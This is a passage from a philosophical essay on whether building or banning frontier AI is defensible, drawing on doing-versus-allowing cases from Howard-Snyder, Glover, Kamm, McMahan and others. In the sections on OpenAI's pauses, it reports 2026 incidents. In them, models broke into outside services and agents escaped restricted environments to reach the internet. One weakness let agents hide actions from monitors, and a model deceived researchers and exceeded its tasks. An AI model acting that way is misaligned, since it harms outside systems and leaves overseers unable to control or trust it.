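The conclusion goes further than Amodei does. His claim is about the total risk, which could fall even if Anthropic did some of the harm itself.

### The torturer's colleague and the second gunman

Frances Howard-Snyder invented two cases that test the step from "someone else would have done it" to "I did no harm", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both. In one, an SS officer called Franz tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have done the torturing in the same way at the same time. If all that matters is whether the death would have happened without Franz, then Franz merely allowed it. That conclusion is absurd, and Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's availability "in no way diminishes Franz's wrongdoing". Hans could have used the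 same excuse if he had taken the shift, since Franz was available, so this reasoning implies that nobody killed the victim, whichever of them did the torturing.

Howard-Snyder built the other case to refute Bennett's count of the ways a person could have moved. An assassin called Sassan is about to shoot Victor. A second gunman, Baxter, will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this, and knows that he could shoot Baxter instead, but he shoots Victor. Victor would still have died if Sassan had done most of the other things he could have done, so on Bennett's count Sassan merely allows the death. Yet Howard-Snyder says that "a clearer case of killing is impossible to find".

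Bennett answered that Sassan at least made Victor die at that moment rather than a little later. Howard-Snyder then changed the story so that Baxter would have killed Victor at exactly the same moment. A company can't stipulate this about a rival's model, which would come out in a different month and have different flaws. Other companies may have been able to train something comparable to OpenAI's models in July 2026, but it is hard to believe that one of them would otherwise have broken into Hugging Face that same week. So a company that argues someone else would have built its model should say how much later the replacement would have come and how much worse it would have been.

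Quinn's and Woollard's accounts handle both cases easily, because neither depends on what would have happened otherwise. The bullet travels from Sassan's gun into Victor, and Baxter has no part in that chain. Similarly, if a company's model harms people, the rivals who would have built one like it have no part in causing the harm. This is a reason to discount the verdicts on misuse that depended on whether the user needed this particular developer's model, since they came from the kinds of test that Howard-Snyder's cases discredit.

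But developers, unlike Franz and Sassan, claim to do the job better than their replacements would. Suppose Franz takes the shift because Hans is crueller and would make the victim suffer for a day instead of an hour. Franz still tortures the victim to death, but he now has something to say in his defence, and the victim might well beg for Franz if given the choice. So the developers' argument depends mainly on their claim to be safer. If a company builds as carelessly as its rivals would, the fact that they would have built the model anyway doesn't excuse it.

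Replaceability also weakens one of the reasons for building. If someone else would soon build a comparable model, patients would get their medicine with the help of that one. The company can then count only the patients who would die during the delay or because the replacement was worse. Amodei's "or" is therefore important, because humanity doesn't lose the benefits to the extent that others would build AI anyway.

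### Glover's weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist considering a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same. Yet Glover defends judging conduct mainly by its consequences, and he thinks the excuse is very hard to answer for anyone who holds that view.

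People sometimes say that their actions make no difference when they mean that the difference is small. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who descend on a village and each eat one villager's lunch. A week later they feel uneasy about doing it again, until they notice that every plate holds 100 beans. This time each bandit takes one bean from each plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where a harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for his fraction of it, even if that fraction is too small to notice.

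Companies can contribute to a race in much the same way. Suppose each of twenty laboratories, by competing, removes one week from the time everyone has to make the models safe. Together they remove more than four months, though each can say that its week hardly matters. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, starts with an easier case, in which a factory owner's waste poisons a girl who would otherwise have lived. He argues that even a small contribution to a large harm has some chance of making a difference. On that view, each laboratory should consider the chance that its week will make the difference.

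The weapons scientist differs from the bandits because if he refuses, the research will go ahead without him. Glover thinks it doesn't help to ask him what would happen if everyone did the same. He draws on David Lyons, who argued that a proper description of an act must include its circumstances. We then have to ask what would happen if every scientist took such a job whenever someone equally qualified would otherwise take it, and the answer is the same as for one scientist. Some of Lyons's critics proposed limiting what the description may include about other people's behaviour. Glover objects that a country that ignored how its rivals would react might disarm alone and be destroyed.

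According to Glover, a better way to answer the scientist is to consider the other effects of taking or refusing the job. If he refuses, he could do useful research that the other applicants might not look for. His refusal might also slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and he could campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and plans to work as slowly as he can without getting sacked, he will have to keep up a lie, and may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life.

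Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. One of his examples is people ceasing to buy a currency because others have stopped. Amodei hopes for a helpful spiral, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. He admits that this works better if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead accelerates the field. Glover warns that we often can't tell where a spiral will begin or how steep it will be, so it would be rash to feel sure whether the race to the top or the acceleration has the larger effect.

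Sometimes the side effects aren't enough to defeat the excuse, as when the scientist is obscure, has a large family to feed and has almost no chance of other work. Glover thinks we should accept the excuse in such cases rather than look for an absolute prohibition. He also rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's Nobel lecture: let the lie come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through me. He thinks someone who follows this principle preserves his own moral purity in a way that leaves other people worse off.

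Glover is criticizing Bernard Williams, who described a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If the traveller shoots one captive himself, the soldiers will free the rest. Williams said it is not obvious that the traveller should accept, because people can lose their integrity by treating their deepest moral feelings as mere discomfort, but he didn't say that the traveller must refuse. Glover imagines the traveller explaining that he has read an interesting article by Williams and will therefore keep his integrity, even though nineteen more people will die.

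The joke works against someone who refuses for the sake of his own record, but it doesn't affect Quinn's defence of constraints, which is about the victim's say over his own body. Glover also objects that the Solzhenitsyn principle assumes it is worse to act with bad results than to deliberately refrain with equally bad results. He doubts this. People who don't share his doubt can accept nearly everything he says about side effects and still think the scientist should turn the job down.

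### Cutting the risk from 10% to 9%

Suppose the existing AI companies, left to themselves, have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone, about eight billion people. A careful laboratory is thinking of competing with them. If it does, it will overtake them and the chance of catastrophe will fall to 9%. But because the laboratory will then be building the most powerful models, any catastrophe will come from one of those models.

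The expected number of deaths, which is the number who might die multiplied by the probability, falls from 800 million to 720 million. A consequentialist who believes these figures will want the laboratory to enter, because entering saves 80 million lives in expectation and she doesn't care whose model causes the remaining risk. She will also consider the founders' other options. If spending the same money on campaigning for a treaty would reduce the risk to 7%, they should do that instead.

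She should also distrust the figures. Suppose the founders think there is a 60% chance that their entry will cut the risk to 8% and a 40% chance that it will speed up the race and raise the risk to 13%. The expected risk is then 10%, the same as without them, so they no longer have a reason to enter. Nobody can estimate such risks to within a percentage point, and founders who stand to become rich have a motive to prefer the lower figure.

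A defender of constraints will focus first on the 9% chance that the laboratory will kill everyone if it enters. A gain of one percentage point may not be enough to justify taking that chance, because a laboratory that stays out can at worst be accused of failing to prevent deaths that other companies caused.

She could still decide that the laboratory may enter. Some defenders of constraints allow breaking them when enough lives are at stake, and 80 million may be enough. It also matters who benefits. In Foot's story of the jeep, the man trapped on the road would die so that five other people could live, but the laboratory lowers the risk for the same people it endangers. In that respect it resembles the gentler Franz.

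But Franz can say that his victim would have died anyway, and the laboratory may not be able to. If the danger comes from the technology itself, so that any company would run into the same disaster, the laboratory's 9% could fall entirely within the original 10%. It would then kill nobody who would otherwise have lived. If the danger comes from each developer's own mistakes, the risks may be independent. There is then an 8.1% chance (90% of 9%) that the laboratory will kill everyone when the other companies would not have.

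Frances Kamm's account of letting die, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, helps explain why this matters. She thinks people have a stronger claim against an agent to what they would have without his help than to what they have only because of it. If the laboratory causes a disaster that would not otherwise have happened, it takes lives that people would have kept without its help, even though it had improved everyone's chances beforehand.

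Amodei says that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and rejects the idea that developing it is like rolling dice with fixed odds. If he is right, a careful developer can do more good, but any disaster it causes is also less likely to be one that would have happened anyway.

### Joining the company

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced a smaller version of this choice in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character. He thought the technology such companies were building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose that risk on everyone. He also thought working there might be the best way he could help.

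He feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about the present one. He expects the company to do more good than harm, mainly because a leading developer is well placed to do things such as share evidence of danger and support sensible regulation, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He adds that the comparison has to include what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He worries that the company has absorbed too many of the people who work on AI safety. If they would otherwise be strengthening governments and non-profits, the world without Anthropic might be better than it first appears.

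Carlsmith thinks it could be right for him to work at Anthropic even if the company does more harm than good, provided that his own work does good. In a footnote, he gives the main consequentialist reason against joining a harmful institution, which is that a new employee should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. He thinks the nature of a particular job can outweigh this reason. A researcher at a harmful company may still do good by finding dangerous behaviour in its models.

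The same footnote distinguishes whether joining does good from whether it is permissible. Joining might have good results and still violate a constraint. It might also be wrong according to some decision theories (accounts of how to choose rationally) on which people should consider more than the effects of their own choice. If many people reason in similar ways, one person's decision helps predict what the others will decide, and perhaps each should choose the policy that would be best for all of them. For example, each of a hundred researchers might correctly think that the company would manage without them, although it might not manage if all hundred stayed away.

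Carlsmith leaves these questions open in the footnote. He has a reasonably strong intuition that some people he knows are right to work at AI companies, including companies he thinks are more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. If that intuition is reliable, the fact that a company is harmful is not enough to show that nobody should work there. But someone who thinks such work violates a constraint will not share the intuition, and Carlsmith gives them little reason to change their mind.

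Carlsmith also considers whether Anthropic should follow the policy it would want every company to follow, namely avoiding the race. He replies that some competitors seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic can't assume they would make the same choice it does. This is similar to Glover's point about the country that disarms alone. Carlsmith thinks that, given how little anyone knows about making superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) safe, the only viable justifications for trying to build it appeal to the possibility that someone else will. He warns that people can misuse this reasoning, for instance by saying others will build it anyway and they want to be part of the action.

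### When the others might slow down too

Anthropic has made its willingness to pause depend on its competitors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it must add as its models become more capable, and once included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

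This makes sense if competitors will carry on regardless. A company with a year's lead can pause for months before anyone takes its place, while one with a week's lead gains very little time by stopping. But if two companies are level and both follow this rule, neither will pause, and each can truthfully name the other as the reason. Franz and Hans could also name each other, but they could instead agree that neither will turn up.

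In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies and governments agree to slow progress enough for companies to make their models safe and for outsiders to check them. He does not propose halting training. His plan has three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for anyone else. The second is for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He says some forms of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons. The third is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

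Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to give outside evaluators the same access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI also supported Amodei, but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man fully endorsed the plan.

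Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but that governments were less receptive. President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Alberto concluded that the slowdown probably wouldn't happen.

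These responses weaken the premise that others would build the technology regardless, but they don't refute it. The heads of three of Anthropic's main rivals have said they support a slower pace. If they mean it, their behaviour depends partly on Anthropic's, so Anthropic cannot treat it as fixed. A company can at least offer to slow down if named competitors do the same, and one that has never made such an offer isn't in a strong position to say they left it no choice.

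If some companies did slow down, one that carried on would profit from their restraint. Lyons thought it unfair to benefit from a shared effort without joining in, like someone who lets others push a car uphill. Glover agrees about the car, because the others have to push harder, but sees nothing unfair in not voting when one's party will win anyway, because that doesn't burden anyone else. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of teaching notes, objects that people who care about fairness think free riding is bad even when it burdens nobody. This disagreement doesn't affect the AI case, because a company that carried on would burden the others by taking their customers.

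By November Amodei was proposing laws on risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and the pace of frontier development. An effective law of this kind would make developers less replaceable, because if one company slowed down, a rival under the same law couldn't take over at full speed.

He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible. That promise makes no exception for competitors, unlike the February policy as Semafor described it. But a company might think its safeguards are inadequate for the next model without believing that safe AI is impossible. The February policy would then let it continue if a rival was close behind. Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would.

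Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable". Feasibility depends largely on what other developers would do, so an enforceable agreement could answer the first objection. But it would strengthen the objection about lost benefits. Patients may still get most of the medicines that AI could help discover if one company stays out while its rivals carry on, but not if every company stops.

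## Declining to build, and stopping others from building

If every AI company stopped work, patients would lose whatever medicines the next models would have helped discover. The companies might each choose to stop, or governments might force them to. Patients would lose the same medicines either way, but different people would be answerable for the loss.

A strong swimmer who sees a woman drowning and stays on the beach withholds help. Suppose instead that he is running into the water to save her when a stranger grabs him and holds on until she has gone under. The stranger blocks a rescue, which means he stops help that someone else would otherwise have given. Most people would think the stranger did something worse than a swimmer who stays on the beach, even one who stays out of laziness.

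Frances Kamm's account of letting die helps explain why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks every case of letting someone die has two features that can make it more acceptable than killing. The victim loses only life she would have had through the agent's help, and the alternative is for someone to interfere with the agent. Both are true of the swimmer on the beach, but neither is true of the stranger, because the woman would have lived without his help and he only had to leave her alone.

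A developer that stops its own work is like a swimmer who stays on the beach instead of rescuing someone, while a state that bans the work is more like a stranger who holds a rescuer back. So opponents of a ban are right that it needs more justification than a voluntary pause, even if both would delay the same medicine by the same number of months. How much more depends on what kind of help the state is blocking and what else the developer would do in the course of providing it.

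### OpenAI stops its own work

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of its training, and once held back a model that it had planned to launch.

The first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the models had also hacked four other services, which it did not name. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a second reason for slowing down: early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be capable of cyberattacks at the level OpenAI classes as critical. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. This stage of training rewards a model for doing well at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. The company restarted it ten days later,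 according to its post *Path to Astra*.

In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the agents found flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

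OpenAI barred the models from the internet when it resumed frontier training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

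OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, drew on press reports that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). On 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

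Suppose a medicine arrives 11 days late because of the September pause, and someone dies in those 11 days. OpenAI would at most have let that person die. It withheld its own machines and engineers' time, and patients had no claim to either. It also had a better reason than the swimmer who stays on the beach, because its own work had created the danger it was dealing with. Similarly, few people would want a paramedic to keep driving an ambulance after its brakes fail, even though taking it off the road also withholds help.

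A developer can sometimes owe people its help. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation cannot defend himself by saying he merely stopped working, because he had taken responsibility for the patient. OpenAI would be in a similar position if it switched off a model that a hospital was using to monitor patients, without giving the hospital time to make other arrangements. But no hospital could yet depend on GPT-6.1 or on a half-finished training run, so a developer can more easily justify stopping before release than after it.

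All three stops were short. They show that a leading company can hold back its own work for a few weeks when it finds a specific fault, but not what it would do if the fault took three years to fix. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely for business customers, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. People who want a long halt therefore have reason to doubt that companies will choose one, and to turn to the state.

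### "A form of murder"

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths. He writes that medicine is in the stone age compared with what humans and machines could achieve together, and that AI could also prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. If people prevent an AI from existing, he calls the deaths it could have prevented "a form of murder".

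Andreessen gives no argument that restricting AI is murder if it leads to deaths. Murderers normally intend to kill. An official who bans the training of large models might foresee that some patients will die for lack of a medicine, but she doesn't want them to die and would be glad if somebody found the medicine another way. Her lack of intent is enough to reject the word "murder", but she could still be doing harm. Philippa Foot thought we may not make a life-saving product if the fumes will kill someone nearby, even though we don't intend his death.

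Andreessen's claim about "any deceleration" is also very broad. OpenAI decelerated AI in September when it spent 11 days repairing its defences. An engineer who retires early decelerates it slightly. If these people are murderers, so is almost everyone who could be working on medical AI and isn't, including investors who put their money into something else. Andreessen presumably doesn't believe this. The charge makes more sense if it applies only to those who forcibly stop others from building.

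Other parts of the manifesto support that reading. Andreessen describes a market as a place where a willing buyer meets a willing seller and they trade only if both benefit. He borrows from David Friedman the idea that people do things for others only out of love, for money or because of force, and he thinks force has failed. On this view, a company that trains a model and sells access to it isn't imposing on anyone, and the official who shuts it down is the first to use force. But this view considers only the buyer and the seller, and their agreement does nothing to protect anyone else the sale endangers.

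A reply to Andreessen in Fortune (2023) asked whether anybody was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what he had to say about the lives that AI could end. The first point is weaker now, because OpenAI intends GPT-6.2 Astra for scientific work as well as for building financial models. A limit on training such systems could therefore slow medical research, even if the officials who imposed it did not intend that. The second point is still good, but it concerns whether a ban is justified, and someone who accepts it could still think that a ban blocks rescues.

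### The surgeon and the gun

Opponents of restriction have a better analogy than murder. Suppose a man forces a surgeon away from the operating table at gunpoint, and her patient dies. Nobody would excuse him because he never touched the patient. A government that enforces a ban on AI also uses the threat of force to stop people who are trying to save lives, so perhaps it has no better excuse for any deaths that result.

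Cancer kills the patients whatever the government does, but a disease also killed the surgeon's patient. So the government can't excuse itself by replying that the disease is to blame unless the gunman can too.

A more promising reply is that patients have no right to a scientist's future work. If a scientist retires a year before she would have found a cure, the people who die that year cannot sue her. Nor can they sue a public body that denied her a grant, though they could sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer. Force doesn't seem to change this. If somebody forced the scientist to retire, he would have wronged her, but it sounds odd to say that he killed the people she might have cured. And a patient can sue a surgeon who abandons him on the operating table, even though nobody used force.

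Lawsuits are rough evidence about morality, because courts have practical reasons for refusing to hear many complaints. The more serious weakness in the reply is its inference that, because patients have no right against the scientist, they have no complaint against someone who stops her. Suppose an off-duty doctor comes across a stranger choking in a park and owes him nothing. She wants to help, but a man with a gun prevents her. The gunman has surely wronged the stranger, even though the stranger had no right to the doctor's help. So a person can have a claim that others not block help even if he has no claim to the help itself.

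It still seems odd to blame the deaths of future patients on the man who forced the scientist to retire, because her help was distant and uncertain. Nobody knows whether she would have succeeded, who would have benefited, or whether a colleague would have found the same cure a few months later. Suppose instead that she has already found the cure and is carrying the only doses to a hospital where forty people need them by the evening, and he locks her in a cellar until midnight. Now he looks just like the gunman, although the patients have no more right to her work than they had before.

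A ban on training new frontier models is closer to the forced retirement. A patient would die because of the ban only if the training would have succeeded, researchers would have used the model to find a medicine they wouldn't have found as quickly without it, and the medicine would have passed its trials and reached her in time. An order to switch off a system that already detects tumours in a hospital would be much closer to the cellar. Both orders are restrictions on AI, so people arguing about "restriction" in general may have different ones in mind.

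The deaths that eventually follow from a ban matter even though they are far removed from it. Suppose a two-year ban would delay by two years a medicine that saves 100,000 people a year, leading to 200,000 deaths. If the chance of that delay is only one in ten, the expected number of deaths is still 20,000. A government would be making a serious mistake if it ignored these deaths because nobody could name the victims.

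Supporters of restriction also object to the word "harm". They say that calling a ban harmful holds it to a higher standard than a policy that merely fails to prevent something bad, and that opponents should instead say how many more people would die under the ban. The objection is fair if opponents mean that the ban does harm, since that is what the two sides dispute. An opponent may answer that it makes no difference to a man dying of cancer whether other people call his death a harm or a forgone benefit. But he would also die if the developer chose to pause. Anyone who thinks that a ban wrongs the man but a voluntary pause doesn't must believe that how people bring about a death matters, as well as how many die. They can't then dismiss that belief when a critic of the AI companies relies on it.

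### Taking away the net

The gunman stops a person from helping. Philosophers have also considered people who remove something that was keeping someone alive, such as a net or a respirator, and they disagree about how to classify the removal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main cases and positions. In one of Jeff McMahan's cases, someone trapped at the top of a burning building jumps. A firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath and leaves to help elsewhere. The jumper's enemy then removes the net and the jumper dies, and the enemy seems to have killed him. Samuel Rickless describes a doctor who has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more people arrive who will die without it. The doctor disconnects the first patient to save the five. It seems more natural to say that he let the first patient die, although he too removed something that was keeping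 a person alive.

Removing an obstacle can be as bad as launching an attack. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that in many guns the trigger works by removing a barrier inside the gun. If removing a barrier could only count as allowing harm, many shooters would merely be allowing their victims to die.

McMahan thinks taking protection away counts as allowing harm only if the agent provided the protection himself and it either needs more from him to keep working or is not yet in operation. A doctor who withdraws a respirator he provided, while the patient still depends on it, therefore allows the death. An enemy who takes away a net he didn't provide does harm.

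Applied to AI, this test favours a developer that withdraws its own model from its own servers, because the developer provided the help and the model needs the developer's computers and electricity to keep running. Read literally, the test also favours Andreessen. A state that bans a private company's model takes away help that it did not provide, so it does harm. The state couldn't defend itself by saying that no medicine yet exists, because the exception for protection that isn't yet in operation covers only the person who provides it.

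But McMahan's test is about the withdrawal of aid, and a ban on training withdraws nothing that patients have already received. Suppose a town planner refuses permission for a factory that would have made safety nets, and years later a man jumps from a burning building in a town that has no net. If the test covered help that nobody has yet created, the planner would have done him harm, just like the enemy who snatched the net away. Hardly anyone would accept this, so it is better to confine the test to protection that people already have, or that is at least on its way to them.

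The state may also have provided some of the help itself. If a company trains its models on government computers and the government decides to use those computers for weather forecasting instead, it is withdrawing its own contribution. McMahan allows that people can act as a team or on one another's behalf, so a government that paid for a model jointly with a company might count as one of the model's providers. His test counts most heavily against a ban when the company has paid for everything and the state's only role is to enforce the ban.

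Rickless thinks that removing a barrier to an existing threat always counts as allowing harm. He thinks we judge otherwise in the burning building case because the enemy's malice distorts our judgment. If a passer-by moved the net to catch five other people who were jumping, he would be letting the first one die. On this view, a government that bans AI merely allows patients to die of diseases that would have killed them anyway.

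But the five other jumpers may also be distorting our judgment, since they give the passer-by an excellent reason to move the net. Suppose instead that he moves it because it is blocking the pavement. He bears the jumper no malice and saves nobody else. It is still hard to believe that he only let the jumper die, so malice can't be the whole explanation.

Matthew Hanser puts such cases into a separate category, "preventing people from being saved". This description suits a ban better than McMahan's does, since someone can prevent a rescue that hasn't begun. Hanser thinks that preventing someone from being saved is, other things being equal, no worse than allowing harm, but that it is worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the agent. A private company's chips and its engineers' labour don't belong to the state. Nobody owns an undiscovered medicine, but the state would be blocking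 it by taking control of other people's property and work. On Hanser's account, then, a ban is worse than merely letting patients die, though the account leaves open how much worse.

Timothy Hall calls these cases denials of resources, and thinks their moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource. Patients have no right to a model that a company hasn't built, but the company ordinarily has a right to use its own computers, so it has the more obvious complaint. Hall doesn't think, however, that the constraints on denying resources come from personal rights that people have independently of politics. That could give a state more freedom to restrict AI than it has to injure people. A company's right to train a model of any size might depend partly on the law, as its right to store explosives on its own land does. Such rights should not depend entirely on the law, because a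 government could then keep medicine from a minority it hated and cite its own statute to show that it had wronged nobody.

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland classify these cases as enabling harm, but unlike Foot they don't treat enabling as a way of allowing it. In their sense, someone enables harm when his action is relevant to it but no complete causal process connects the action to the victim. A ban fits this well, because the official's order stops the training and the disease then kills the patient without any causal process running from the order to her body. Barry and Øverland think people must bear greater burdens to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and greater burdens still to avoid doing it. If a state doesn't impose a ban, the burden is whatever danger the public then faces from the models. To excuse a ban, that danger would have to be greater than one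 that would excuse failing to fund a cure, but it needn't be great enough to excuse poisoning the patients.

### Patients who wanted untested drugs

American judges have considered a claim that the state was blocking a rescue. The Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, a patients' group, sued the Food and Drug Administration, which keeps drugs off the market until companies have tested them. The group argued that terminally ill patients with no approved treatment left had a constitutional right to obtain drugs that had passed only the first phase of human trials, a small test mainly of safety. In 2006 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed, two to one, but the full court reversed that decision in 2007, eight to two, in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*.

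The group relied partly on an old rule of American common law that a person can be liable for intentionally preventing someone from giving necessary aid to a person in danger. The full court answered that the rule covered only necessary aid, and that nobody had yet shown these drugs to be safe, let alone effective. A medicine that a future AI model might discover is much further from meeting that standard, since nobody knows what it is.

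The ruling was about constitutional law and does not establish a general moral principle that only proven help counts. If someone throws a frayed rope to a drowning man and a bystander pulls it away because it might not hold, the bystander seems to have wronged the man, since the rope was his only chance. The dying patients could make the same complaint about being denied a drug that might not work.

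They could also say that they were asking to take the risk themselves, since a poisonous drug would harm the people who had chosen to swallow it. The regulator was mainly protecting patients from their own treatment, which many people regard as a weak reason to stop a dying adult from trying something. Supporters of an AI ban can argue instead that a dangerous model could kill people who never chose to take the risk.

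### The man in the road

Kamm imagines a plague of poisonous snakes that will reach a town in a few hours and kill everyone without protection. Someone is driving five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom. A sixth healthy person is blocking the road, and the driver won't arrive in time unless she drives over him. It seems wrong for her to do this, even though the five will otherwise die. Kamm uses the case to show that the distinction between doing and allowing harm isn't just one between losing something and failing to gain it, since all six are healthy and stand to lose their lives.

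Suppose a farmer sees that the driver is about to run over the man in the road, and parks his tractor in her way. He has blocked a rescue, and the five passengers will die without their anti-venom. But the driver wasn't entitled to save them by running someone over, and they weren't entitled to have her do it, so the farmer is defending the man in the road. If building frontier models is like driving over that man, then a government that bans it is also defending others, and the patients who miss out are like the passengers. Andreessen's willing buyer and willing seller correspond to the people in the car, and their consent doesn't cover the man in the road.

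Whether building a frontier model is like driving over the man in the road depends first on how likely it is to kill anyone. The man will certainly die if the driver goes on, but nobody knows whether the next model will kill anybody. Every ambulance has some chance of hitting a pedestrian. A farmer would be wrong to block ambulances with his tractor over a one in a million chance, but most people would want him to if the chance were one in two. So a ban counts as defence of others only if developers are not entitled to impose that much danger on them for the sake of people the model might save. That threshold depends partly on whether the people in danger have agreed to the risk and whether they stand to benefit.

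The number of patients also matters. Some philosophers who accept constraints think these constraints give way when enough lives are at stake. If the car were a convoy carrying anti-venom for five million people, these philosophers might allow the driver to go on. The farmer would then be blocking a rescue the driver was entitled to carry out. So someone who believes AI will soon cure most diseases but still wants to ban it needs to believe that it poses a very grave danger.

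A ban must also protect the people it is meant to defend. If a second driver will run the man over whatever the farmer does, five people die because of the tractor and nobody is saved. The first driver cannot excuse herself by pointing to the second, for the same reason that Franz could not excuse himself by pointing to Hans. But the farmer must consider what the second driver will do, because his justification is that he is protecting someone. A country that bans frontier training while developers elsewhere carry on as before may delay its own patients' medicine without making anyone safer.

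If the farmer could carry the man to the verge in two minutes, he would have no good reason to leave the tractor across the road all day. Governments also have less drastic options than a complete ban. They could require developers to isolate their training runs from the internet, or allow work on narrow medical systems while restricting general models. On this argument, a complete ban is defensible only if such measures would leave too much of the danger in place.

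The incidents of 2026 give the argument some support. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Models can therefore endanger outsiders while a company is still training and testing them, so a state can have people to defend before a model is released. But those incidents involved intrusions into computer systems rather than deaths. They make a good case for compulsory isolation and monitoring, even if these slow research down. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, which is a modest burden for keeping them out of other people's systems.

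A ban lasting years would need evidence of something much worse. Its supporters can reasonably treat the break-ins as an early sign, since the models got past controls that OpenAI had relied on, and more capable models may get past better ones. That is an inference about systems that don't exist yet, but the medicines the patients hope for don't exist yet either. A government cannot defend stopping developers for two years if they can make their training safe in a few weeks, but the farmer has a reason to leave his tractor where it is if nobody knows how to make training safe.

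## Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it

The driver rushing five people to hospital knows she will kill the man in the road if she keeps going, but a developer training a frontier model doesn't know that doing so will kill anyone. The developer does not want a catastrophe and may never cause one. Critics who say it must stop anyway often appeal to the constraint against doing harm, so they have to explain how a rule against killing people can also forbid conduct that only might kill them.

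The constraint against doing harm seems to cover acts that risk harm, even when no harm follows. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she sleeps on. If the constraint applied only when harm followed, he would not have violated it, which is hard to believe. Such a constraint also couldn't guide decisions, because people would have to act before they could find out whether the act was permitted.

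In *Is Risk a Harm?*, the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein gives a bolder answer, arguing that exposure to risk is in itself bad for a person. On that view, the man harmed the stranger when he pulled the trigger, and a developer that runs a serious chance of killing people has already harmed them, even if none of them dies as a result. Finkelstein also counts a chance of a benefit as a benefit, so an AI company could therefore say that it has benefited those same people by giving them a chance of a cure. It may be more natural to say that the man wronged the stranger without harming her. Either way, the constraint now covers risks, but it has become too broad because it covers nearly all of them.

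### The drive to work

A constraint against doing anything that might kill someone would forbid much of ordinary life. Anyone who drives to work might kill a pedestrian, and anyone who goes to a party with a cold might start a chain of infection that kills an elderly person.

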